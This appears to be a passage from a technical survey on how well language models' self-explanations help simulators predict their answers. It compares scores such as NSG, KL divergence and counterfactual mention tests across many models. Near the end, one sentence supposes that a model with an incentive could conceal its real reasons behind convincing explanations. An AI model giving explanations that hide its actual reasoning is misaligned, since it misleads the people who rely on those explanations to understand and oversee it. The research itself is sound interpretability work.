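The two-case explanation, which got the best pair of scores under the earlier system, now comes third. An explanation can also score below zero. If the explanation had been that the model approves applicants with incomes below 65,000 and refuses those with higher incomes, the simulator would predict the decision correctly for only four of the ten applicants, for an NSG of -0.2.

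A single score can identify both narrow and vague explanations here because nobody picked the applicants to suit the explanation, and the simulator has to make a prediction for every applicant. On ten applicants written to suit it, a loosely worded two-case explanation could have raised accuracy from 50% to 100% and scored a perfect 1. A narrow explanation leaves the simulator guessing about all the cases it doesn't cover, and it gets no credit for the few it does cover if the simulator would have been right about them anyway. With a vague explanation, the simulator makes the same guesses as before, unless the explanation changes how it guesses.

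### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues applied NSG to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets consist of records turned into short descriptions of people, and the target model has to predict something about each person, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will soon leave. The two descriptions in each of these pairs differ in at most two features. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

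Five models served as simulators. The prompts for the record datasets described the target model as a doctor or analyst whose reasoning might differ from the simulator's own, and asked the simulator to predict that person's next assessment. Some of the results follow, in per cent, averaged over the five simulators.

| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | NSG |
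|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 7.8 | 30.8 |

Of the 18 models, Qwen 3 0.6B scored lowest, with a gain of 3.8 points and an NSG of 11.0%, and Gemma 3 4B scored highest, with a gain of 10.8 points and an NSG of 36.5%. Every model's gain was statistically significant, but even the best explanations removed only about a third of the simulators' errors.

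The table also shows that subtraction changes how the models rank. Gemini 3 Flash has the highest accuracy with the explanation, but it was also the easiest model to predict without one. Its explanations removed a smaller share of the prediction errors than those of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. NSG rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models.

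NSG varied more with the subject of the questions than with the model. Averaged over all the models, it was 42.8% on the diabetes records and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. The dilemmas may be harder to explain honestly, but their counterfactuals were also made differently, by changing the number of people in each group. Mayne and colleagues also tested questions about social stereotypes, with counterfactuals written by a language model. NSG on these was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, closer to the dilemmas than to the medical records.

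### What an explanation adds beyond the answer

The size of the gain depends on what the simulator knew when it made its first prediction. Mayne and colleagues also ran a version for the Qwen 3 family in which the simulator began with only the counterfactual, without the target model's answer to the original question. With this baseline, Qwen 3 0.6B had the highest gain in its family instead of the lowest. This tiny model chose the same one of the two possible answers almost every time, so seeing one answer helped the simulator a lot in predicting the next. The standard baseline already includes the original answer, so gains over it better measure the effect of the explanation alone.

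A second complication is that any sensible explanation might help, even if it came from another model. A paragraph on why a high tumour grade is dangerous could help a simulator predict many different models. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the top three GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. In the other four families, the difference ranged from 1.7 to 3.0 points.

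One pair of explanations shows how the difference can arise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee in an entry-level sales job would leave soon. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5 stressed her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. In the counterfactual, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted she would stay, but Sonnet 4.5 still predicted she would leave. All five simulators predicted the target model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

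Mayne and colleagues take the consistent advantage of self-explanations as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The advantage is real, but borrowed explanations still earned about nine tenths of the score in every family. Most of the NSG therefore measures information that another capable model could have supplied from the question and answer alone. That information still helps someone predict the model, but the few points left after subtracting the score of a borrowed explanation are more relevant to what a model reveals about itself.

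Part of the gain also comes from simulators less often predicting a change when the target model's answer stayed the same. Explanations cut the rate of this error from 17–39% to 12–20%. Some of that improvement may depend little on the explanation's content, since any confident argument for an answer could make the answer seem more stable.

This suggests a third baseline, always repeating the original answer. If a target model gave the same answer to both questions in 80% of pairs, repetition would score 80%, about as well as simulators did with most of the explanations in the study. An explanation could then have a respectable NSG without helping anyone who already knew that the model rarely changes its answer. Reporting the accuracy of repetition next to NSG would show whether this is the case, and it would take little extra work because it needs only the target model's answers.

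### Distance as a measure of reach

NSG has no separate term for how widely an explanation applies, but researchers can measure this by varying the distance between the explained input and the counterfactual. For records, a natural measure of distance is the number of features that differ, called the Hamming distance. Mayne and colleagues drew new pairs for Qwen3-32B with maximum distances of one, three and five features, and found that NSG fell as the distance grew. They tested only one target model this way, but this is the result we would expect if explanations mainly describe how a model treats similar cases.

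Plotting NSG against distance would show an explanation's reach more directly than generality does. In the loan example, the explained applicant earns 60k and has no past default. If we count income band and past default as the two features, the ten applicants divide as follows.

| Features that differ | Applicants | Accuracy without explanation | NSG: two cases | NSG: broad | NSG: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
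| 0 | 3 | 100% | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 1 | 5 | 40% | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The broad explanation becomes less useful as distance increases because it leaves out defaults. The two-case explanation doesn't help at distance one but does at distance two, because one of its cases is at that distance. A real rule shouldn't produce that pattern, so the plot would reveal an explanation that only lists cases. The narrow explanation, which is not in the table, scores 0 at both distances.

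This is harder with free text, which has no list of features to count. The similarity measures used for generality could replace the feature counts, but they would introduce their own errors, such as rating a paraphrase as less similar to the original question than a question about something else.

### Instability, averages and ceilings

The first row of the loan table shows a weakness of NSG. When the simulator is right every time without the explanation, accuracy cannot improve and the formula divides by zero. Baselines just below 100% are nearly as bad. With 100 predictions, one more correct prediction raises NSG by 2 percentage points if the baseline is 50%, but by 20 points if it is 95%. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% gives an NSG of -200%.

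Mayne and colleagues largely avoid this by averaging over thousands of predictions, with baselines mostly around 70%. GPT-5.2's NSG was 34.7% (95% confidence interval 32.3% to 37.2%). The NSG of a single explanation would be far noisier. With ten counterfactuals and a baseline of 70%, it could only change in steps of 33 points.

Averages can also hide serious failures. Gemma 3 12B had an overall NSG of 33.7% but scored -30.4% on the moral dilemmas, where anyone who relied on its explanations would have done better to ignore them. All four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models had significantly negative scores on that dataset.

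In the worst cases, roughly 5 to 15% of pairs depending on the target model, all five simulators were wrong despite having the explanation. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a never-married white woman earned more than $50,000, mainly because she was an executive. Its answer changed when the woman was black and divorced, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Across the income data, however, changes of education or occupation made unanimous errors more likely, while changes of race, sex or age did not.

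Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, which may be too strong for some of them. The count has no baseline, so it includes pairs that all five simulators would have got wrong even without the explanation. A fairer count would include only pairs where the explanation turned correct predictions into wrong ones.

Some prediction errors occur because target models are inconsistent, not because of the explanation. Mayne and colleagues estimate that even a simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The two models' actual scores were almost the same, 35.6% and 34.9%, but Qwen's explanations achieved about 46% of the estimated maximum and Gemma's about 38%.

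In one dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because it had to pick something. Even if this was true, it could not help a simulator that had to name one answer, so the score gives a model no credit for accurately explaining that it has no firm preference.

### Simulators that may decline to guess

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth, January 2026) makes a similar comparison but lets model simulators decline to guess. It tests explanations of StrategyQA answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the weaker simulator and GPT-4.1 as the stronger one. It reports the *guess rate*, the share of counterfactuals on which the simulator makes a prediction, and selective accuracy, the share of those predictions that are correct. Overall accuracy counts every refusal to guess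 as wrong, so it equals guess rate multiplied by selective accuracy.

Hong and Roth's main score is the rise in overall accuracy when the simulator sees the explanation. For the weaker simulator, the rise averaged 0.302 with chains of thought and 0.315 with post-hoc explanations. For the stronger one, the averages were 0.149 and 0.156.

Much of the reason these gains are so much larger than those in the study of 18 models is the scoring rule. A simulator forced to answer "yes" or "no" is right about half the time even if it guesses at random. Counting refusals as errors lowers accuracy below what a forced choice would give, especially without an explanation, because explanations greatly reduce the number of refusals. The last column below estimates the gain if every refusal were replaced by a coin flip. All three rows use the weaker simulator and chain-of-thought explanations, and each arrow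 goes from the result without the explanation to the result with it.

| Target model and counterfactuals | Guess rate | Selective accuracy | Overall accuracy | Gain | Gain with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, questions written by GPT-4 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.84 → 0.88 | 0.48 → 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5, questions written by GPT-4 | 0.62 → 0.94 | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.48 → 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
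| GPT-3.5, key term replaced | 0.24 → 0.82 | 0.55 → 0.62 | 0.13 → 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

In the second row, the simulator made more guesses with the explanation, but they were no more accurate. The second and third rows use the same explanations, but these seem to help about 1.6 times as much when the counterfactual replaces the question's key term with a related word. Most of that difference disappears with coin flips. Without the explanation, the simulator made no guess on three quarters of the reworded questions, so its overall accuracy there had more room to rise.

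A gain in overall accuracy can come from better predictions, greater willingness to predict, or both, so researchers should also report guess rate and selective accuracy.

The 28 human volunteers had no such option. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. This was about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that chance could easily produce. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations measurably improved people's accuracy, but the evidence is much stronger for the large rise in the volunteers' confidence.

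### How the questions change the score

Hong and Roth wanted to know whether the choice of counterfactual affects how useful an explanation seems, and the volunteers' results suggest that it does. The table shows the volunteers' accuracy on four of the seven kinds of question, with 100 questions of each kind.

| Counterfactual | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker or stronger quantifier, such as "some" for "all" | 0.82 | 0.84 |
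| Supporting facts added to the question | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Background assumption changed to reverse the answer | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The last two columns differ too little to interpret, but the rows differ enough. On the quantifier questions, people did well by assuming that the model would answer as before, which left little for an explanation to improve. On the reversed questions, the same assumption made them do worse than a coin flip, so there was plenty of room for improvement, but explanations seldom mentioned the condition that had changed. One volunteer noted that an explanation about buying a Boeing 737 relied on all the conditions being met. The volunteer couldn't tell what the model would say once the follow-up changed one of them.

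An explanation can score badly because the questions are too easy or because they are about something the explanation didn't need to cover. Counterfactuals are most informative when simulators often fail without the explanation and a good explanation would contain the information they need.

The questions that meet that description vary with the simulator. For the weaker model simulator, replacing the key term gave the largest gain in four of the six combinations of target model and explanation format. For the stronger one, changing a quantifier was among the best and most stable tests. Adding supporting facts was much less effective with the stronger simulator, whose average accuracy on those questions was already 0.627 without the explanation, compared with 0.405 for the weaker one.

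### How the simulator changes the score

The same thing happened in the larger study, even though its simulators could not decline. Mayne and colleagues report each simulator's accuracy as a percentage, and the NSG column below is calculated from their figures.

| Simulator | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 11.9 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 33 |
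| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 79.5 | 11.3 | 36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 5.2 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 4.8 | 23 |

The two strongest simulators gained less than half as much as the others. Normalizing narrows the gap but doesn't close it, so an NSG of 24% from one simulator and 34% from another could come from equally good explanations. The comparison between simulators is imperfect because the two strongest predicted about 20,000 pairs each and the rest about 122,000.

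A capable simulator can work out much of what a weaker one would learn from an explanation. As simulators improve, the same explanation will probably improve their predictions less, so a falling score over the years need not mean that explanations are getting worse. To track progress, researchers would have to keep the same simulators or retest old explanations with new simulators.

The models' rankings were more stable across simulators than their scores. The five simulators' rankings of the 18 target models had a Kendall's W of 0.75, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Leaving out any one simulator barely changed the overall order, and most of the changes were among models in the middle whose scores were too close to separate. NSG is therefore better suited to comparing models within one study than to setting a standard such as "at least 30%".

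These simulators are all models, and people may gain less than even the strongest of them did. The volunteers' NSG of about 5% came from different questions and an older target model, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table. But it is a reason not to assume that explanations help people as much as they help models.

### Highlighted evidence against written rationales

Because the method needs only predictions, it can compare very different kinds of explanations. In June 2026, Hong and Roth used it in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* to compare models' own rationales with feature attributions, which score parts of the input by how much they influenced the answer. A program called MExGen produced the attributions by altering the input and observing how the output changed. Hong and Roth then used a fixed template to turn the results into sentences, for example stating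 that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence and quoting it.

The three target models, all small and open, each answered two questions about the same Wikipedia passage. Some of the questions had no answer in the passage. GPT-5 mini was given the passage, the first question and the target's answer to it, and predicted the target's answer to the second question, with and without the explanation of the first answer. These are the percentage-point gains in predictions that exactly matched the target's answer when the explanation was included, over 1,204 pairs.

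| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Most influential words only | -0.3 | -1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's own post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's own chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

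A quoted sentence helped three to five times as much as the model's own justification, even though the simulator already had the whole passage and the quotation only identified which part had mattered. Quoting the three most influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Isolated words were useless, probably because they convey so little out of context.

Hong and Roth conclude from the rewritten version that fluent wording doesn't make an explanation more useful. That seems right, but the second row suggests that presentation also affects the simulator. Those explanations contain the full sentence plus its key words, yet for Llama they helped only about half as much as the sentence alone. This difference could come from how GPT-5 mini handles a particular template, so it needs checking with other simulators. DeepSeek-R1, which Hong and Roth used as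 a second simulator for Llama's explanations, also gained most from chains of thought (17.9 points) and, among the attributions, gained most from quoted sentences.

The large advantage of chains of thought over post-hoc explanations is new. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision, and the January study found almost identical gains for the two formats. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite in a related comparison, where the Qwen 3 models' explanations for the user gave a higher NSG than their raw reasoning traces, which were more than five times as long. The task may account for some of the advantage of chains of thought. When both questions concern one short passage, a model that reasons through it step by step is likely to mention facts that are relevant to the second question too.

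One of Hong and Roth's examples shows this. The second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and without an explanation the simulator predicted a date. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and with it the simulator correctly predicted that the target model would decline to answer. The explanation improved the prediction by nearly stating the answer to the new question, which is the leakage that testing on other inputs was supposed to prevent.

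Llama's chains of thought raised the accuracy of predictions by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers, so about three quarters of the gain came from information about the passage or from habits the three models share. The third prediction in leakage-adjusted simulatability, made from the explanation without the passage, would show how often the chain of thought had supplied the second answer.

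## Scores for probabilities, cited factors and open-ended outputs

Precision and NSG both depend on whether one predicted answer matches one actual answer. A simulator that was 51% sure gets the same credit as one that was 99% sure, and the scores don't distinguish a target model that answers "yes" 55% of the time from one that always does. Matching also requires a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't work when the target model writes a summary or gives medical advice.

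### Forecasts instead of guesses

The simulator could instead state a probability $q$ that the target model will answer "yes". A scoring rule then compares this forecast with the actual answer. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) calls a rule strictly proper if the expected score is best only when the forecast equals the true probability, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. Let $y$ be 1 if the target model answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no". The two best-known rules of this kind are:

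$$\text{Brier score} = (q - y)^2 \qquad \text{log loss} = -y \ln q - (1-y)\ln(1-q)$$

Lower is better for both. If the target model says "yes" with probability $p$, the expected Brier score is:

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the simulator does best by setting $q$ equal to $p$. Accuracy isn't strictly proper, because it counts forecasts of 51% and 99% as the same prediction. The plain distance between $q$ and $y$ is worse, because it rewards overconfidence. If $p$ is 0.7, the expected distance is $0.7 - 0.4q$, which is smallest when the simulator claims to be 100% certain. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies proper scoring rules to the confidence that language models state in their own answers, but the rules work equally well for forecasts about another model.

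In the loan example, suppose the simulator forecasts 95% for whichever decision an explanation implies, and 50% when the explanation implies nothing, because the model approves half of the ten applicants. These are the average scores.

| Explanation of the approval | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None, or vague ("overall profile") | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Narrow ("about 60k, no default") | 0.20 | 0.56 |
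| Broad ("at least 50k, otherwise refused") | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Wrong ("below 65k, otherwise refused") | 0.54 | 1.82 |
| Complete | under 0.01 | 0.05 |

The vague explanation leaves the forecast and its score at the baseline, while the wrong but specific one more than doubles the loss. The difference is larger for a single misleading case. The model refuses the applicant who earns 70k and has a past default. A 50% forecast of approval for that applicant has a log loss of 0.69, while the broad explanation leads to a 95% forecast of approval, which has a log loss of 3.00.

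No rule about abstaining is needed here, because a simulator that can't infer an answer can say 50%. A vague explanation that only makes the simulator more confident now worsens the score. If it led the simulator to give everybody a 95% chance of approval, the log loss would rise to 1.52, though accuracy would stay at 50%. The 28 volunteers whose confidence rose much more than their accuracy might well have scored worse with explanations than without.

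The drawback is that the score also measures how well the simulator judges its own uncertainty. The broad explanation beats the narrow one on the Brier score but loses on log loss, which penalizes confident errors more heavily. If the simulator had forecast 80% instead of 95%, the broad explanation's log loss would have been 0.50, better than the narrow explanation's. At 99%, it would have been 0.93, worse than with no explanation.

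### The ALMANACS benchmark

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, scored explanations this way for two small open models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They didn't need to wait for a "yes" or "no", because they could read the probability of each answer directly from the target model. If $y$ is now the target model's own probability of "yes" and $\tilde{y}$ is the simulator's forecast, their main score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

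$$\text{KL} = y \ln\frac{y}{\tilde{y}} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-\tilde{y}}$$

KL divergence is the expected log loss minus the loss that even a perfect forecast would have, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and worse forecasts score higher. If the target model says "yes" 70% of the time, a forecast of 50% scores 0.08 and a forecast of 95% scores 0.32, even though the 95% forecast would do better on accuracy.

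Mills and colleagues also report the total variation distance, which for two answers is $|y - \tilde{y}|$. It is easier to understand, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a simulator assigns a 60% chance to the target model's probability being 0.9 and a 40% chance to it being 0.1. The simulator would minimize the expected distance by forecasting 0.9, ignoring the other possibility, but would minimize the expected KL divergence by forecasting the average, 0.58.

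The benchmark covers twelve topics, including hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and sycophancy. Each topic has 15 templates, and each template is a short scenario with five blanks. The test questions include phrases that never occur in the training questions, so the simulator can't just interpolate between known answers. The questions have no objectively correct answer. If they were about calculus, an "explanation" that only taught calculus would help people predict any model that usually gets them right, even if it contained no information about that model.

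GPT-4 was the simulator. For each test question, it received the ten most similar training questions with the target model's probabilities and, in most conditions, an explanation of each answer. It never received an explanation for the test question itself. Mills and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation with a control that had none. The table shows the mean KL divergence over the twelve topics.

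| Explanations shown to GPT-4 | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own written rationale | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Words with the most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Words picked by Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Integrated Gradients estimates how much each word contributed to the answer. No kind of explanation reliably beat the control. Most of the rationales' apparent harm for the 7B model comes from one topic, situational awareness, where they raised the divergence from 0.12 to 0.27. On the other eleven topics, the average divergence is about 0.08 with or without rationales.

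One possible reason for the null result is that GPT-4 couldn't use explanations. To test this, Mills and colleagues replaced the target model with a simple formula whose workings they knew. Without an explanation, GPT-4's divergence was 0.54. An imprecise description of how each blank influenced the answer reduced it to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. The imprecise description, which they call vague, still specified which phrases pushed the answer towards "yes" and which blanks mattered most, so it isn't vague in the sense used for the loan example.

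So GPT-4 was able to use a good explanation, at least of a simple rule. But this test was easier than the one with rationales in two ways. Each description covered the whole rule, whereas each rationale covered only one answer, and the starting divergence was 0.54 rather than 0.10 or 0.08, which left far more room for improvement. In the later study by Mayne and colleagues, the simulators saw one of the target model's answers before predicting, instead of ten. That may be part of why explanations helped there, though the gains on moral dilemmas were small.

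Ten people also made the same kind of forecasts for the 3B model. No method clearly helped them overall either, although written rationales helped with hiring decisions. GPT-4 predicted better than they did in nearly every condition. Mills and colleagues therefore think the benchmark is more likely to miss a real benefit for people than to show a false one.

### Whether the explanation mentions what changed the answer

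In another group of tests, researchers edit the input, see whether the target model's answer changes, and check whether its explanation mentions the edit. These tests don't use a simulator. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced a version that inserts words into the input. If an inserted word changes the answer, the new explanation should mention that word.

For insertion $i$, let $I_i$ be 1 if it changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let $E_i$ be 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word. The counterfactual test (CT) then measures:

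$$\text{CT} = \frac{\sum_i E_i I_i}{\sum_i I_i}$$

This is the proportion of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that an explanation that repeats the whole input will always get a perfect score, even though it also includes every word that didn't matter.

They also object to treating impact as all or nothing. An insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can change the top answer, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not, though its effect is much larger. They measure impact by total variation distance instead. If $P$ and $Q$ are the target model's probabilities before and after the insertion, then:

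$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word:

$$\text{CCT} = \text{corr}(E, \text{TVD})$$

In one case, Llama 2 70B had to judge whether some horses pulling a carriage were scrawny. Inserting the word "joyous" before "horses" shifted its probabilities by 0.7, and its explanation was that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. Because "joyous" had a large effect, mentioning it raises the correlation. Mentioning an inserted word that had no effect would lower it, and explanations that always repeat the whole input give no information about which words mattered.

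Siegel and colleagues tried both tests on Llama 2 models with three datasets. These are the results for the 70B model when it answered first and explained afterwards.

| Task | Answer-changing words mentioned (CT) | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 70.7% | 0.411 |
| ECQA: common-sense questions with five options | 75.9% | 0.083 |
| ComVE: which sentence defies common sense? | 30.0% | 0.172 |

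The ECQA explanations score best of the three on the mention test but worst on the correlation, because they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words had any effect. Siegel and colleagues suggest this is because ECQA explanations tend to be long and repeat much of the question. The models were imitating human-written examples in the prompt, so the verbosity may come from the people who wrote them.

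### How correlation rewards brevity

In the 2025 follow-up, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues show that correlation has its own bias. They tested 75 models, with 20,000 insertions per dataset. A simpler score, phi-CCT, which uses $I$ instead of total variation distance, accounts for 92% of the variation in CCT, compared with only 9% for the original mention test. Phi-CCT doesn't require probabilities, so researchers can use it on models whose developers don't release them.

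It also makes the bias easy to see. Let TPR be the proportion of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, and let FPR be the proportion of other inserted words that they mention. If $k$ is the number of answer-changing insertions divided by the number of others, then:

$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{\sqrt{(k \cdot \text{TPR} + \text{FPR})\,(k(1-\text{TPR}) + 1 - \text{FPR})}}$$

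Suppose a model's short explanations mention 30% of the inserted words that matter and 5% of those that don't, while its long ones mention 80% and 40%. If the two kinds of insertion are equally common ($k = 1$), the long explanations score higher, by 0.41 to 0.33. If only one insertion matters for every 50 that don't ($k = 0.02$), the same short explanations score higher than the long ones, by 0.15 to 0.11.

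Real insertions are closer to the second case. On ComVE, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer, and both correlations were higher for the model's concise explanations than for its comprehensive ones. How often random adjectives change an answer depends mainly on which insertions the researcher chooses, so it's a poor reason to prefer one length of explanation.

Siegel and colleagues propose a score, the F-AUROC, that avoids this problem. They ask the same model for explanations at five levels of detail, plot TPR against FPR for each level, and measure the area under the outer boundary of the points. A score of 0.5 means that mentions are uninformative, and 1 is perfect. Together, the two kinds of explanation in the example above would score 0.74 for any value of $k$. Repeating the whole input gives a point at the corner where both rates are 1, which adds nothing to the area.

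Larger models did better than smaller ones within each family, and all the scores rose with accuracy on the tasks, with F-AUROC rising most consistently. The trend may not hold when a model has an incentive to conceal its real reasons. Siegel and colleagues warn that an accurate model answering ordinary common-sense questions can usually give its real reasons and still sound convincing.

The rarity of changed answers causes a different problem in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which adapts the tests to models that interpret images. Its version of the simple test divides failures by all the examples, including those where the answer stayed the same:

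$$\text{vCT} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i I_i(1 - E_i)$$

If only 1.4% of changes affected the answer, explanations that never mentioned a change would score 98.6%. The paper notes this and also reports how often explanations mentioned the change when the answer changed.

Mention tests avoid the problem of simulators that guess, but they reward some explanations that a reader couldn't use. "We considered income and past defaults" names both factors in the loan model's rule and no others. It would score well on any of these tests if the decisions changed only when those factors did, but it doesn't give the income threshold or the effect of a default. The tests also look only for specific words, so they miss synonyms and don't penalize an illogical explanation that contains the right words. A high score is evidence that an explanation picks out the right factors, which is useful for finding hidden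 biases, but testing whether the explanation supports predictions still requires a simulator.

### Sets of acceptable outputs

For free text such as a summary, an explanation can rule out some outputs, but nobody can predict the exact wording. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore treat the simulator's prediction as a set of acceptable outputs, and count it as correct if the target model's actual output is in the set. They keep the earlier definition of generality, with cosine similarity.

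No one could list all the acceptable summaries of an article, so the researchers estimate the set from the pieces into which they split the explanation, which they call atomic units. "Focus on the key event and specify when it occurred" might become one unit, "key event and its timing". If a unit appears in the counterfactual input, it should also appear in the output. Let $U(t)$ be the units of the explanation $e_x$ that appear in a text $t$, so that $U(e_x)$ contains all of them. For a counterfactual $x'$, the acceptable outputs $o$ are:

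$$h_{e_x}(x') = \{o : U(x') \subseteq U(o)\}$$

The rule that a simulatable counterfactual must contain every unit then means that $U(x') = U(e_x)$. Precision is the proportion of units that appear in the actual output $M(x')$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|U(M(x'))|}{|U(e_x)|}$$

The formulas are not quite consistent. An output that lacks one unit is by definition outside the acceptable set and should count as a wrong prediction, but the precision formula gives it partial credit. If an explanation had four units and each independently appeared in 85% of outputs, its precision would be 85%, but only 52% of the outputs would be in the acceptable set. These precision scores are therefore not comparable with those for yes-or-no questions.

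Both versions favour explanations that make few claims about the output. Suppose a model's summaries include the key event 98% of the time, its date 80% of the time and a quotation 50% of the time. Suppose also that every article has a key event, 90% give a date and 60% contain a quotation, all independently.

| Units in the explanation | Articles it applies to | Outputs with every unit | Precision (share of units) |
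|---|---|---|---|
| Key event | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Key event, date | 90% | 78% | 89% |
| Key event, date, quotation | 54% | 39% | 76% |

Each added unit narrows the set of acceptable outputs, which makes the explanation more informative but harder to satisfy. It also excludes articles that lack that unit. "Include the key event" scores best in every column, though a reader would expect the key event anyway. In the extreme case, an explanation with no units would make every output acceptable and could never be wrong.

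Partial credit also rewards padding. Adding to the last explanation a second easy unit, such as the article's main subject, could raise its precision from 76% to nearly 82% without telling the reader anything new.

### News summaries and medical advice

Student annotators judged the explanations for both of Limpijankit and colleagues' tasks. GPT-4 Turbo was the target model, and it also wrote the counterfactuals and split up the explanations.

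| Measure | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, chain of thought | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, post-hoc | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generality, chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Generality, post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Simulatable counterfactuals | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |

News explanations may apply less widely than the figure of 74 out of 76 suggests. In a separate run, only 18 of 30 news counterfactuals were simulatable. In the automatic evaluation, with GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator, between 61% and 77% of the news counterfactuals remained in the results. The paper's detailed breakdown of the news counterfactuals also adds up to 78, not 76, but this makes little difference.

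The automatic evaluation also included other target models. These are their precision scores.

| Target model | News, chain of thought | News, post-hoc | Medical, chain of thought | Medical, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

For news, chains of thought score higher than post-hoc explanations for all three models, the opposite of the human result, so neither format is reliably better there. For medical advice, post-hoc explanations score higher in both evaluations, possibly because of the prompts. The chain-of-thought prompt asks for an explanation with several next steps and then a concise suggestion, so the explanation may list steps that the suggestion leaves out. A post-hoc explanation can go through the steps the model has already suggested.

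### How much of the gap vagueness could explain

Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that models explain themselves better on skill-based tasks such as summarizing than on tasks that depend on stored knowledge. The scores fit this conclusion, but precision measures different things for news and for medicine. A news output gets credit if it contains something of the right kind, such as a quotation or a key event. For medicine, the researchers had to sort the units into symptoms and suggestions, because it isn't clear which suggestion answers which symptom. They used the symptoms to decide whether a counterfactual was simulatable and the suggestions to calculate precision. A medical output therefore gets credit only for repeating a particular piece of advice, such as using a saline nasal wash.

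The standard for news could be very easy to meet. One demonstration in GPT-4 Turbo's annotation prompt is about a kidney donation that led to transplants for six patients. In it, the word "six" in the summary is enough to satisfy an explanation that calls for "aggregated statistics". The human annotators didn't use this prompt, so the example doesn't explain their scores.

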